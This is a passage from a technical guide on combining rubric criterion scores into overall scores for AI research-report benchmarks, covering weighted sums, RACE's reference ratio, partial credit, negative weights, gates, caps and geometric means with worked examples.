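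When Aich and colleagues deliberately moved weight from essential criteria to the other criteria, the rank correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the first step and then barely changed, while the core weight share kept falling, from 0.72 to 0.47, 0.25 and finally 0.08. An evaluator should therefore calculate both, since the correlation can show that the order is wrong and the core weight share shows how much weight is misplaced. The panel should consist of people who know the subject and haven't seen the weights.

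## Adding criterion scores up to an overall score

Once a rubric has weights, combining the judge's scores takes only multiplication and addition. The harder decisions are how to handle a criterion that doesn't fit the task, how to score a report that partly meets a requirement, and when to deduct points for a mistake.

### The weighted sum

The evaluator works from the bottom of the tree to the top. Within each dimension, they multiply each criterion's score by its criterion weight and add up the results. They then multiply each dimension's score by its dimension weight and add again:

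$$S_d = \sum_k w_{d,k}\, s_{d,k} \qquad\qquad S = \sum_d W_d\, S_d$$

Here $s_{d,k}$ is the score on criterion $k$ of dimension $d$, $w_{d,k}$ is that criterion's weight, $S_d$ is the dimension score, $W_d$ is the dimension weight and $S$ is the total. Since the weights sum to 1 at both levels, the total stays on the same scale as the criterion scores.

Suppose a city asks for a report on how to replace its diesel buses with electric ones by 2035. The table below gives an invented rubric and a judge's scores out of 10, both for the report and for a reference report on the same task. (RACE's real rubrics are larger, with about 25 criteria per task by Sharma and colleagues' count.)

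| Dimension | Criterion | Criterion weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Covers the cost of buses, chargers and grid connections | 0.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Comprehensiveness | Describes the experience of other cities | 0.4 | 6 | 7 |
| Insight | Explains which routes to convert first | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Insight | Tests the plan against higher electricity prices | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
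| Instruction following | Gives a year-by-year plan to 2035 | 0.7 | 9 | 8 |
| Instruction following | Keeps to the budget in the request | 0.3 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | Has a clear structure | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Readability | Explains technical terms | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |

The report's score for comprehensiveness is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2. The next table gives all the dimension scores, with the dimension weights from the charging-station example in RACE's prompt. The last column is the report's lead over the reference, multiplied by the dimension's weight.

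| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference | Weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.2 | 7.0 | +0.060 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6.0 | 7.5 | −0.525 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8.7 | 8.0 | +0.140 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8.5 | 7.5 | +0.150 |
| Total | 1.00 | 7.275 | 7.450 | −0.175 |

The report scores higher on three of the four dimensions but lower overall. Its whole deficit in insight comes from the criterion on which routes to convert first.

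With equal dimension weights of 0.25, the totals would be 7.6 and 7.5, and the report would score higher. If the other three dimensions keep their current proportions, the report falls behind once insight's weight passes about 0.26. A model that sets the weights could easily give insight 0.25 in one trial and 0.30 in the next, which would reverse the ranking.

### What RACE's ratio does

RACE adds one more step. It divides the report's total, $S$, by the sum of that total and the reference's total, $R$:

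$$\text{final score} = 100 \times \frac{S}{S+R}$$

The bus report gets 7.275 / (7.275 + 7.45), or 49.4. With equal dimension weights, it would get 50.3.

Only the proportion between the two totals matters:

| Report's total compared with the reference's | Final score |
|---|---|
| Half | 33.3 |
| 20% lower | 44.4 |
| 10% lower | 47.4 |
| Equal | 50.0 |
| 10% higher | 52.4 |
| 20% higher | 54.5 |
| Double | 66.7 |

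Even an excellent report scores far below 100, because the denominator includes the reference report's score as well as its own. A bus report with 10 out of 10 on every criterion would get only 57.3, since the reference scored 7.45.

A RACE score below 50 therefore shows only that the reference report got a higher total, not that the system's report met less than half of the requirements. Sharma and colleagues seem to read RACE scores as percentages of requirements met. They note that leading systems score below 50% on *DeepResearch Bench*, put this next to their own finding that no system reached 70% on their criteria, and conclude that the systems share fundamental limitations. That may be true, but the RACE scores don't show it. The two kinds of score are easiest to confuse when a paper reports both on a 100-point scale, as *Dr.Credit* (2026) does in evaluating its method for training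 research agents.

Scores above 50 do occur. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested 13 systems on longer, more detailed versions of the *DeepResearch Bench* requests. Google's agent averaged 50.95, and the others ranged from 30.06 to 48.28. The same reports would all score lower if the benchmark adopted stronger reference reports, so RACE scores are comparable only when the references are the same.

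Dividing the final score by 100 minus the final score gives the report's total as a fraction of the reference's total. In the original results, Google's agent scored 48.88, or about 96% of the reference's total, and OpenAI's agent scored 46.98, or about 89%. The 1.9-point gap between their scores is therefore a gap of about 7% of the reference's total. These conversions are approximate because the published scores are averages over many tasks.

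*DeepResearch Bench* advises readers to look at the rankings and the proportional differences between scores, and compares RACE scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100. The advice about rankings is sound, but the comparison understates the gap, because a score of 45 corresponds to 82% of the reference report's total, not 90%.

The ratio cancels some differences in how generously the judge marks. If the judge raises both totals by 10%, the final score doesn't change, but if it adds the same number of points to both, the score moves toward 50. For example, adding 2 points to totals of 5 and 7 moves the score from 41.7 to 43.8.

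RACE's judge rescores the reference each time it scores a new report, so the reference's total can vary. Suppose one report and the reference both get 7.5, then another report gets 7.6 while the reference gets 7.8. The second report has the higher total but the lower final score, 49.4 against 50. This correction is useful if the judge scored both the second report and the reference more leniently in that run. If the reference's total rose by chance, the ratio adds an error to the final score. An evaluator can estimate the size of this error by scoring one report several times and recording the reference's total each time.

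Du and colleagues give the ratio only for the overall score, but they report dimension scores apparently on the same scale. If RACE uses the same ratio for each dimension, the bus report gets 50.7 for comprehensiveness, 44.4 for insight, 52.1 for instruction following and 53.1 for readability. The weighted average of these is 49.2, slightly below the overall score of 49.4. An overall score calculated from published dimension scores will therefore probably differ slightly from the published overall score.

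### Criteria that don't apply

Suppose the readability criterion about technical terms doesn't apply, because the city's engineers wrote the request and know all the terms. Scoring it zero would lower the bus report's readability from 8.5 to 4.5 and its total by 0.6, although nothing in the report is wrong on this point. Dropping the criterion is better, but the evaluator must then decide where to reassign its weight.

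If one of the two readability criteria is dropped, spreading its weight over every remaining criterion in the tree would shift the balance between dimensions, as rescaling can in RubricsTree. Readability's weight would fall from 0.15 to 0.081. Giving all of the dropped weight to the other readability criterion keeps the dimension at 0.15, but that criterion alone then determines the readability score.

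Han and colleagues leave inapplicable items out of every average in *DEER*. For each requirement, they average the coverage items and the quality items separately, then average the two results. They also use unweighted averages to combine requirements into subdimensions and subdimensions into dimensions. Suppose a requirement has three coverage items, with scores of 8, 6 and "not applicable", and one quality item with a score of 4. Coverage averages 7, so the requirement gets 5.5. Averaging all three scores together would give 6, because coverage would count twice as much as quality.

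*DEER*'s formulas allow different items to apply to different reports on the same task, which can reward a report for attempting less. For example, the judge may give a report with a weak calculation a 3 for its method, but decide that the item doesn't apply to a report with no calculation. The second report then avoids the low score.

An evaluator can prevent this by deciding which criteria apply before seeing any reports. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, do this for a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets. Of its 129 criteria, 93 apply to every task. Someone decides once per task which of the other 36 are relevant. For instance, a criterion that a single date should drive the whole timeline applies only to tasks that involve time. Each task ends up with between 105 and 126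 criteria, but the 12 categories have the same weights in every task.

Scoring also has to distinguish criteria that don't apply to a report from content the report lacks. In FACT, the citation check in *DeepResearch Bench*, the accuracy of a report that cites nothing is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. Du and colleagues count such a report as 0% accurate and keep it in the average. If they dropped it, an agent could keep its accuracy high by citing sources only on tasks where its citations were likely to be accurate.

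### Partial credit

RACE's 0 to 10 scale allows partial credit. A rubric that uses verdicts needs a rule for converting each verdict into a share of the criterion's weight. Sharma and colleagues give half credit for "partially satisfied", and *Dr.Credit* uses five levels for one of its test sets, worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

These numbers are based on the assumption that a half-met requirement is worth half as much as a fully met one, which isn't always true. An electric bus plan that budgets for the vehicles but not the chargers may be of no use to the city. The evaluator can allow for this by deciding in advance which criteria permit partial credit.

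*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) penalizes errors more than omissions. In three of its five dimensions, a model's answer gets full credit for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it, nothing for an omission and minus half for an error. One answer fully met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it earned 2.5 of 7 points, or 35.7 out of 100. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.3. The larger penalty for errors makes sense in medicine, where a wrong dose can do more harm than no dose.

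### Negative weights

Some faults don't correspond to any one requirement. For these, the rubric writer can add a criterion that describes the fault and give it a negative weight. The rubric that Sharma and colleagues wrote for the social media request includes these three criteria:

- Identifies at least five areas of society that social media affects (+5).
- Mentions a law or policy response in at least one area (+3).
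- Makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations (−4).

The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the report meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A report that meets only the first criterion gets 5/8, or 62.5%. If it also makes blanket statements, it gets (5 − 4)/8, or 12.5%.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that a report gains no points on a negative criterion even when it avoids the fault, so the negative weight is left out of the denominator. The most a report can earn here is therefore 8 points. A perfect report would score 200% if the denominator were 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, and only 67% if it were 5 + 3 + 4 = 12.

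The penalty is divided by the total of the positive weights, so the same negative weight has less effect in a larger rubric. A fault with a weight of −4 lowers the score by 50 percentage points in a rubric with 8 positive points, but by only 5 in a rubric with 80. Rubric writers who choose weights one criterion at a time may not notice this, so they should work out how many percentage points each fault would lower the score.

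*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, uses a different scale to compare models on particular categories of criteria. In some categories, every criterion for a question is negative, so there are no positive points to divide by. *PRBench* therefore uses *min-normalized* scoring, which measures where each score falls between the lowest and highest possible scores. The table applies both methods to the social media rubric.

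| What the report does | Points | Share of positive points | Min-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both requirements and avoids the fault | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Meets only the first requirement and avoids the fault | 5 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Meets only the first requirement and commits the fault | 1 | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Contains nothing | 0 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Commits the fault and does nothing else | −4 | −50% | 0% |

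Both methods put the five reports in the same order, but min-normalized scoring gives a blank page 33.3% for avoiding the fault. The reports would also get the scores in the last column if the rubric's writer had turned the fault into a requirement, such as "Supports its statements about mental health with citations" (+4). So under the usual method, a rubric's writer can lower the scores on a task just by wording a requirement as a fault. This can distort a benchmark's averages if some experts like to write negative criteria and others don't.

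A simple pass rate also rewards a report for faults it avoids. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) gives both a weighted score and an unweighted pass rate for each report on *DRACO*, and counts an avoided fault as a pass. About 10.5% of *DRACO*'s criteria (415 of 3,934) are negative, so a blank page would have a pass rate of about 10.5% but a weighted score of 0.

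Partial credit on a negative criterion lowers the score. Suppose a report identifies five areas, ignores policy and makes a few unsupported statements, so the judge marks the fault as "partially satisfied". With half credit, the report loses 2 points and scores 3/8, or 37.5%. If the evaluator then switches to two levels by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", the report loses no points for the fault and scores 62.5%. The switch makes grading stricter for requirements but more lenient for faults. An evaluator who wants strict grading throughout should count a partly committed fault as committed.

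Negative criteria can also confuse the judge. If the criterion is "Makes blanket statements without citations", a careful report should get the verdict "not met", which looks like a failure. *RubricHub* (2026) therefore instructs its judge to decide whether the fault is present rather than whether the answer is good. In one of the prompt's examples, the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information" and the answer correctly says that smoking is harmful, so the right verdict is "not met". A judge that got this backwards on the social media rubric would lower a careful report's score from 62.5% to 12.5%. A quick test is to have the judge score a blank page, which shouldn't lose points for any fault that involves writing something.

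Deductions can give two very different reports the same overall score. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) score *DRACO*'s criteria from 0 to 4 and illustrate their formula with an answer that earns 50 of 60 possible points, then loses 30 for a fault. It scores 33.3%, the same as an answer that earns 20 points and has no faults, although the first needs a correction and the second needs much more content. The paper therefore also reports credit earned and penalties separately, which is worth copying in any rubric with negative weights.

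### Scores below zero

A report with serious faults and few strengths can score less than zero. Some evaluators keep the negative score, and others *clip* it, which means raising it to zero.

Neither Sharma and colleagues' formula nor EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes their benchmark, clips scores. EvalScope uses two levels instead of three, so its results aren't directly comparable with those in the original paper. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, gives the main argument for not clipping, which is that a wrong answer with fabricated details is misleading and so deserves a lower score than one that is merely unhelpful.

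The cancer-care evaluation clips each dimension's score to between 0 and 100, which can remove the distinction between omitting a criterion and making an error on it. Suppose a dimension has four equally weighted criteria, and an answer meets one, omits one and makes errors on the other two. It scores 25 − 12.5 − 12.5 = 0. If the omission were a third error, the score would be −12.5, which clipping raises to 0, so the extra error doesn't lower the score. However, clipping also prevents a negative score in one dimension from reducing the credit earned in others.

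Akyürek and colleagues average the scores over all questions and then clip the average, following HealthBench, an earlier benchmark of health conversations. Negative scores on individual questions therefore lower the average, and clipping changes the result only if a model's average is below zero. The order of these steps can change which system wins, as in this invented example with two tasks.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, then clip | Clip each task, then average |
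|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −50% | 15% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

System A wrote one very good report and one harmful one. Clipping each task's score at zero hides how bad the second report was and puts A ahead. It is safer to keep negative scores on individual tasks and, if a negative average would confuse readers, clip only the final score. The choice probably matters little when systems do fairly well, like the three that Sharma and colleagues tested, but it could matter a lot for weak systems or rubrics with heavy penalties.

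### Averaging over tasks

The last step is to combine a system's scores on all the tasks. The usual method is to divide each task's points by that task's maximum, then take a plain average. Adding up the raw points instead would give more influence to tasks with longer rubrics. Suppose a system earns 8 of 10 points on one task and 10 of 40 on another. Its scores are 80% and 25%, which average 52.5%. Pooling the points gives 18 of 50, or 36%, because the second task has four times as many points.

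In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang and colleagues justify the method as a way to make every task count equally, however many criteria it has and whatever scale its weights use. Otherwise, tasks written by an expert who tends to give high weights would count for more. *Dr. Bench* (2025) avoids the problem by requiring experts to write rubrics whose criteria add up to 30 points for each task.

In their Council paper, Wu and colleagues count between 16 and 77 criteria per task in *DRACO*. Finance has 20 of the 100 tasks but about 24% of the criteria, so pooling criteria across tasks would increase its influence. Even if every task has equal weight, finance counts more than three times as much as law, which has only six tasks. That imbalance is reasonable if the mix of tasks reflects what users ask for. A law firm choosing a system should look at the law score separately, and an evaluator who wants the subjects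 to count equally can average within each one first.

RACE's ratio puts every task on a common scale, but it also rewards consistency. A total 20% above the reference's gains 4.5 points, while one 20% below loses 5.6. Suppose the reference has a total of 7 on each of two tasks. A system with totals of 7 and 7 averages 50, while one with totals of 9 and 5 averages 49.0, though both average a total of 7. Many users would also prefer the consistent system, since they can't tell in advance which report they will get.

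Sometimes a system crashes or asks a question instead of writing a report. Leaving that task out of the average would inflate the scores of systems that fail on the hardest requests. The evaluator should give the missing report a zero and publish the number of failures, so that readers can tell an unreliable system from one that writes poor reports.

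## When a failure should not be offset by other strengths

A weighted sum lets good work on some criteria make up for a failure on another. Suppose the electric bus report recommends starting with the city's longest routes, using buses that can't complete them on one charge. The judge lowers the report's score from 5 to 0 on the criterion for explaining which routes to convert first. This criterion has a global weight of 0.175, so the total falls only from 7.275 to 6.4. A city that followed the report would own buses that can't run their routes, yet the report still scores fairly well because of its clear structure, defined terms and year-by-year schedule.

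### When adding scores is justified

Decision theory has an exact condition for when a sum can represent someone's preferences. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain it with reference to a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. With three or more criteria, a suitable sum exists if and only if the criteria are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means that, for any group of criteria, the person's preferences within the group don't depend on the levels of the criteria outside it. In symbols,

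$$(x, z) \succsim (y, z) \quad \text{implies} \quad (x, z') \succsim (y, z')$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two sets of levels for the group, $z$ and $z'$ are any two sets of levels for the other criteria, and $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as".

A city choosing between bus reports can easily violate this condition. The city prefers a clear report to a confusing one if the advice about routes is right, but it may be better off with the confusing one if the advice is wrong, because officials are less likely to act on it before somebody checks it. (An expert might still prefer the clear report, since its error is easier to spot.) No set of weights can represent the city's preferences, because in a weighted sum, clearer writing either always raises the total or always lowers it.

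Smith and Dyer focus mainly on a second condition, *difference independence*, which they think many analysts overlook. It requires an improvement on one criterion to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Anyone who rates each criterion separately and then adds the ratings also assumes this. In their example, the value of a life is the product of terms for health, length and consumption. The trade-off between any two terms doesn't depend on the third, so the first condition holds. But better health is worth more over a longer life, so the second fails, and adding separate ratings can rank the options wrongly.

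One part of a report is often worth more when the other parts are good. A detailed bus schedule, for example, is more useful when the advice about routes is sound. If the value of a bus report is the product of its scores for costs, schedule and route advice, a report with 5 for each is worth 125, and one with 9, 9 and 1 is worth 81. Adding the scores gives 15 and 19, which ranks the worse report higher. A geometric mean gives the right order, as does adding the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent for ranking.

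### Gates and critical nodes

A *gate* is a criterion whose failure sets a score to zero or reduces it, whatever the other criteria earned. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-search tasks, builds gates into its rubric trees by marking some nodes as critical. The score of a node $v$ depends on its children:

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \text{average of the non-critical children} & \text{if every critical child scores 1} \\ 1 & \text{if every child is critical and scores 1} \end{cases}$$

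One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and the five items are non-critical, so an answer with four suitable items within the budget scores 0.8. If the same items exceed the budget, the answer scores 0. Each item also has critical requirements, and a wardrobe that fails one of them scores 0. This lowers the answer's score by only 0.2, because the failed requirement is lower in the tree and applies only to the wardrobe.

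Under this formula, staying within the budget earns no points when there are non-critical items to average. A critical node must also score exactly 1, so one that scores 0.9 because of a small fault deeper in the tree still sets its parent to zero. Designers who want to give partial credit inside a node should therefore avoid marking it as critical.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains models with a rubric that gates each dimension, giving credit only when all of that dimension's criteria are met. If every criterion earned a fixed share of the reward, a model could meet the easy ones and skip the one that matters. A failed dimension doesn't cancel credit for the others.

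Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, makes the case for a gate at the top of the tree. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks, each with five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0, and any other answer scores

$$0.40 + 0.35\,g + 0.25\,i$$

where $g$ and $i$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria it meets. In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for an engineer who once sued a former employer. If one goal depends on feedback from colleagues, the engineer can blame a failure on their bias. Maloo argues that this weakness compromises the whole document, however good the rest is.

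The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. A weighted sum would have given it credit for this competent work, even though it often addressed the wrong problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a softer gate. It sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion (scoring below 0.5 out of 1) or only partly meets two or more (scoring at least 0.5 but below 1). This could work for a rubric with three verdicts, but it would be far too strict on RACE's scale. If the bus rubric's criteria on costs and routes were both essential, the reference report would score zero despite getting 7 and 8 out of 10 on them.

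### Discounts and caps

In *FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), three senior financial professionals reviewed 75 AI-written reports. The prose was generally fluent, but all 75 reports got the lowest rating for readiness. The experts first checked whether a report was fit to deliver, then whether it was recognizable as institutional research, and only then whether it had all the detailed components.

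*FinReportBench* follows this order with three layers:

- *Deliverability* has four checks, such as whether the report is readable. Failing a required check sets the total to zero.
- *Report identity* has four items that distinguish institutional research from, say, a web page or a slide deck.
- *Institutional completeness* has 27 items, including compliance information, sources and charts.

If a report passes the first layer, its total is

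$$S = 100 \times \frac{g_1 + (S_1/100)\,g_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the points it earned for identity and completeness, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the points available, and $S_1$ is its identity score as a percentage. Suppose a report earns 10 of 20 identity points and 60 of 80 completeness points. A plain sum would give it 70. Its identity score is 50%, so the formula halves its completeness points and gives it (10 + 30)/100, or 40.

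The formula also changes how much a developer gains from each improvement. In this example, another completeness point adds 0.5 to the total, while another identity point adds 4, one directly and three by reducing the discount on the 60 completeness points. Evaluators can't see this eightfold difference in the written weights, so they should work out a few such cases before adopting a discount.

The effect on real scores was large. MiniMax M2.7, the highest-scoring model, averaged 40.0 for identity and 46.6 for completeness, but its total was only 22.6. Tang and colleagues prefer a discount to a cap because a discount avoids sudden jumps in the score.

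To validate the method, three experts sorted 18 reports into three tiers, which gave 71 pairs with a clear order. Two of the three judge models matched the experts' order on all 71 pairs, and the third matched it on 70. But 45 of the pairs compared a published report with an AI-written one, and these should be easy to order. A plain sum might have ordered the pairs just as well, so the result is only weak evidence for the discount itself.

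*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, uses both gates and caps. Failing a gate gives a score of 0, while failing a "blocker" caps the score at a value such as 0.60. Four of the models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, so all-or-nothing scoring would barely separate them. Blockers allow partial credit but prevent a program that lacks an essential property from scoring well.

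### Geometric means and minimums

A weighted geometric mean raises each dimension score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

$$G = \prod_d S_d^{\,W_d} = \exp\Big(\sum_d W_d \ln S_d\Big)$$

A weighted geometric mean gives the same total as a weighted sum when all the dimension scores are equal. Otherwise its total is lower, and the gap grows as the scores become less balanced. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated long videos, compares scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets average 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

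A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. *VAHBench* prevents this by raising very low scores to a small floor, but the choice of floor can change the total a great deal. If the bus report scored 0 for insight, its total would be 1.7 with a floor of 0.1 and 0.77 with a floor of 0.01. Scores below the floor also become indistinguishable.

A geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, scores of 5 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 have a geometric mean of 3.1. If the evaluator relabels the same levels from 0 to 4, the scores become 4 and 0, and the geometric mean is 0. A weighted sum would fall by only 1. Geometric means therefore suit scales on which zero indicates that the quality is absent.

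Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, use a geometric mean to score how well research reports cover a subject. They build trees of related facts from Wikipedia and check which ones each report includes. *Breadth* measures coverage of the main branches, and *depth* measures how far the report follows chains of related facts, with reduced credit beyond a missing link. The overall score for a task is

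$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

where $B$ is breadth and $D$ is depth. A report with 60 for both scores 60, but one with 90 and 30 scores only 52.

In practice, the geometric mean hardly affected the ranking of the 16 systems tested, because none had a large enough imbalance between breadth and depth. Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.04, based on average scores of 53.09 for breadth and 61.91 for depth, and would have scored 57.50 with a plain average of the two. Based on the published scores, switching to the plain average would reverse only one pair of systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of Qwen3.8 Max, which were 0.14 points apart.

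Huang and colleagues also compared their scores with expert ratings of 72 reports. The average rank correlation for overall quality was 0.833, versus 0.597 for a count of the facts each report covered. This supports the method as a whole, but the two scores also differ in how they credit related facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometric mean.

Using the lowest dimension score as the overall score prevents strengths in other dimensions from offsetting a weak one, but it also ignores every improvement outside the weakest dimension. Evaluators who need a pass or fail decision can instead set a passing score for each dimension and keep the weighted sum for ranking.

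*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) tests minimum scores for individual criteria on records of AI agents' work. In one example, an agent gets 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted mean of 3.8 passes an overall threshold of 3.5, but it fails a minimum of 3 for reasoning. Across three benchmarks, the version with minimums had an average correlation of 0.77 with human judgements, compared with 0.72 for the weighted mean.

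On a scale that stops at 5, a high enough overall threshold can keep one dimension's failure from going unnoticed, though Ding also claims that no overall threshold can. A threshold of 3.9 would reject the agent in the example, whose total is the highest possible with a 1 for reasoning. But it would also reject an agent with scores of 4, 4 and 3, which has a total of 3.7 and no serious weakness. Separate minimums for each dimension can reject the first agent and still accept the second.

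### The rules applied to the bus report

The table compares six rules on the bus report as originally scored, on the version with the wrong routes, and on the reference report. The discount multiplies the points from the other three dimensions by the insight score divided by 10. If the score for explaining which routes to convert first is below 6, the cap limits the total to 6 and the gate sets it to 0.

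| Rule | Original report | Wrong routes | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7.275 | 6.4 | 7.45 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 7.19 | 5.96 | 7.44 |
| Discount based on insight | 5.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Cap | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.45 |
| Lowest dimension | 6.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 7.45 |

The geometric mean does little to penalize the wrong routes. The report still gets 7 for testing its plan against higher electricity prices, so its insight score is 3.5, and the geometric mean uses that score rather than the zero within the dimension. An evaluator worried about one criterion needs a rule that applies directly to it.

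The cap and the gate apply directly to it, but they give the weak explanation and the wrong one the same total. A single point can also change the gate's result. If the judge had given the original explanation 6 instead of 5, the report's total would have been 7.45, the same as the reference's, instead of 0.

### A test of fixed combination rules

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (August 2026) tests whether fixed combination rules improve agreement with existing scores. A model turns the rubric into a small program before seeing any responses. The program can combine scores, convert them to another scale, or apply gates, such as a cap on the score of an unsafe response. A judge then scores the criteria, and the program calculates the total.

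The study compared these programs with flat weighted aggregation of the same criterion judgements. The table shows how often each method's 1-to-5 score exactly matched the dataset's, averaged over six runs with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Dataset | Weighted aggregation | Fixed program | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.26% | 50.05% | 5.79 |
| HelpSteer2 | 40.49% | 43.75% | 3.26 |
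| BiGGen | 41.91% | 44.51% | 2.60 |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.96% | 33.32% | 0.36 |

The programs matched the right score exactly more often on all four datasets, but the last gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.45 to 0.84 points. Weighted aggregation was more often within one point of the right score on HelpSteer2 (82.43% against 80.81%) and BiGGen (80.93% against 80.49%), so the programs made more errors of over one point on those two datasets.

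Both methods used the same judgements, so the gains must come from how the scores were combined. They don't show that gates helped, because the programs also averaged and rounded scores in their own ways. Most of the responses were also much shorter than research reports. The study is modest evidence for applying a rubric's combination rules in code, but it doesn't establish which rules to choose.

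### The case against gates

Gates magnify judging errors, because one wrong judgment on a critical node can erase the whole score. In a check of *Mind2Web 2*, the automated judge was wrong on 7 of 720 criteria, or about 1%. But the benchmark's rubrics average 34 criteria, so if errors are independent, about 28% of answers have at least one error, though not all of these errors affect a critical node. The human checker made 27 errors on the same 720 criteria, so replacing the automated judge with a person wouldn't solve the problem.

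Research reports are often harder to judge, and a judge's errors add up across mandatory criteria. If a judge is right 90% of the time on each of five criteria and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all five will pass the gate only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). *KWBench* uses a single judge model, and Maloo acknowledges that agreement between judges needs to be checked. Maloo also cites the top eight models' similar average scores on the tasks they pass (76.6% to 84.1%) as evidence that the gate isn't noisy. But a gate that failed answers at random could produce the same pattern if the models were about equally good on the other criteria.

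Strict gates also create many ties. All 16 models in *KWBench* scored zero on 107 of the 223 tasks, so nearly half the benchmark did not distinguish them. An answer that fails one mandatory criterion gets the same score as one that fails all five, so a developer who fixes four of the five failures sees no improvement in the score.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long conversations, limits gates to failures that are naturally yes or no, such as reaching the wrong core conclusion. It uses weighted criteria for qualities that vary by degree, because a gate would treat one missed detail the same as twenty.

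Someone should check any zero that can reject a report by itself. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), experts score each dimension from 0 to 3, and a 0 on any dimension rejects the report. For certain zeros, reviewers read the expert's written explanation and raise the score to 1 if it describes a report that fits a 1. An evaluator using a model judge could do something similar by running the judge several times on each dimension that scored a rejecting zero and sending mixed verdicts to a person.

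### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on what a failure does to the value of the rest of the report.

| Rule | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | An improvement on one criterion is worth about the same whatever the other scores are |
| Geometric mean | Every dimension makes the others more valuable, and zero means the quality is absent |
| Discount | One quality, such as sound route advice, determines how useful the others are |
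| Cap | A failure rules out a good score, but the evaluator still wants to rank the weaker reports |
| Minimum for each dimension | Someone must decide whether a report is good enough to use |
| Gate | A yes/no failure makes the report unusable, and the judge can detect it reliably |

An evaluator can test which description fits by showing a few likely readers two reports, one excellent apart from the failure in question and one mediocre throughout. If the readers would choose the first, a weighted sum may be fine. If they would reject it however good the rest was, the rubric needs a gate or a minimum score for that failure.

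For the bus report, the gate at 6 out of 10 is a poor choice because the judge could easily have given one point more. A yes/no criterion such as "Recommends only buses that can complete their routes" would make a better gate. The evaluator could leave the quality of the explanation in the weighted sum. The evaluator could also publish both the final score and the total before the gate is applied, so that developers can see small improvements.

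Gates can also cause problems with RACE's ratio, because the reference report can fail one too. If the reference failed a gate and the evaluated report passed, the evaluated report would get 100 however mediocre it was. If both failed, the ratio would be zero divided by zero. It is safer to calculate the ratio from the ungated totals, then apply the gate only to the evaluated report's final score.

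## How much the weights change the result

In the electric bus example, raising insight's weight above about 0.26 changed which report scored higher. Careful weighting can take hundreds of model calls or many hours of expert time, so it helps to know how often such reversals happen with real reports. The published results differ, partly because the experiments test different things.

### Experiments in which weights made little difference

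*DeepResearch Bench* removed RACE's weights and measured agreement with the human experts again. This was part of an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The last column gives the average rank correlation with the experts on the 37 tasks where they were more consistent.

| Version of RACE | Pairwise agreement rate | Matches out of 900 | Rank correlation |
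|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.33% | 642 | 0.591 |
| No criterion weights | 70.67% | 636 | 0.563 |
| No dimension weights | 70.89% | 638 | 0.572 |
| No weights at all | 71.11% | 640 | 0.582 |

Removing all the weights lowered agreement by only 0.22 percentage points. All four agreement rates fit a total of 900 comparisons rather than 300, so this drop would be two matches. Removing the reference report lowered the number of matches by 43, and using fixed criteria lowered it by 27.

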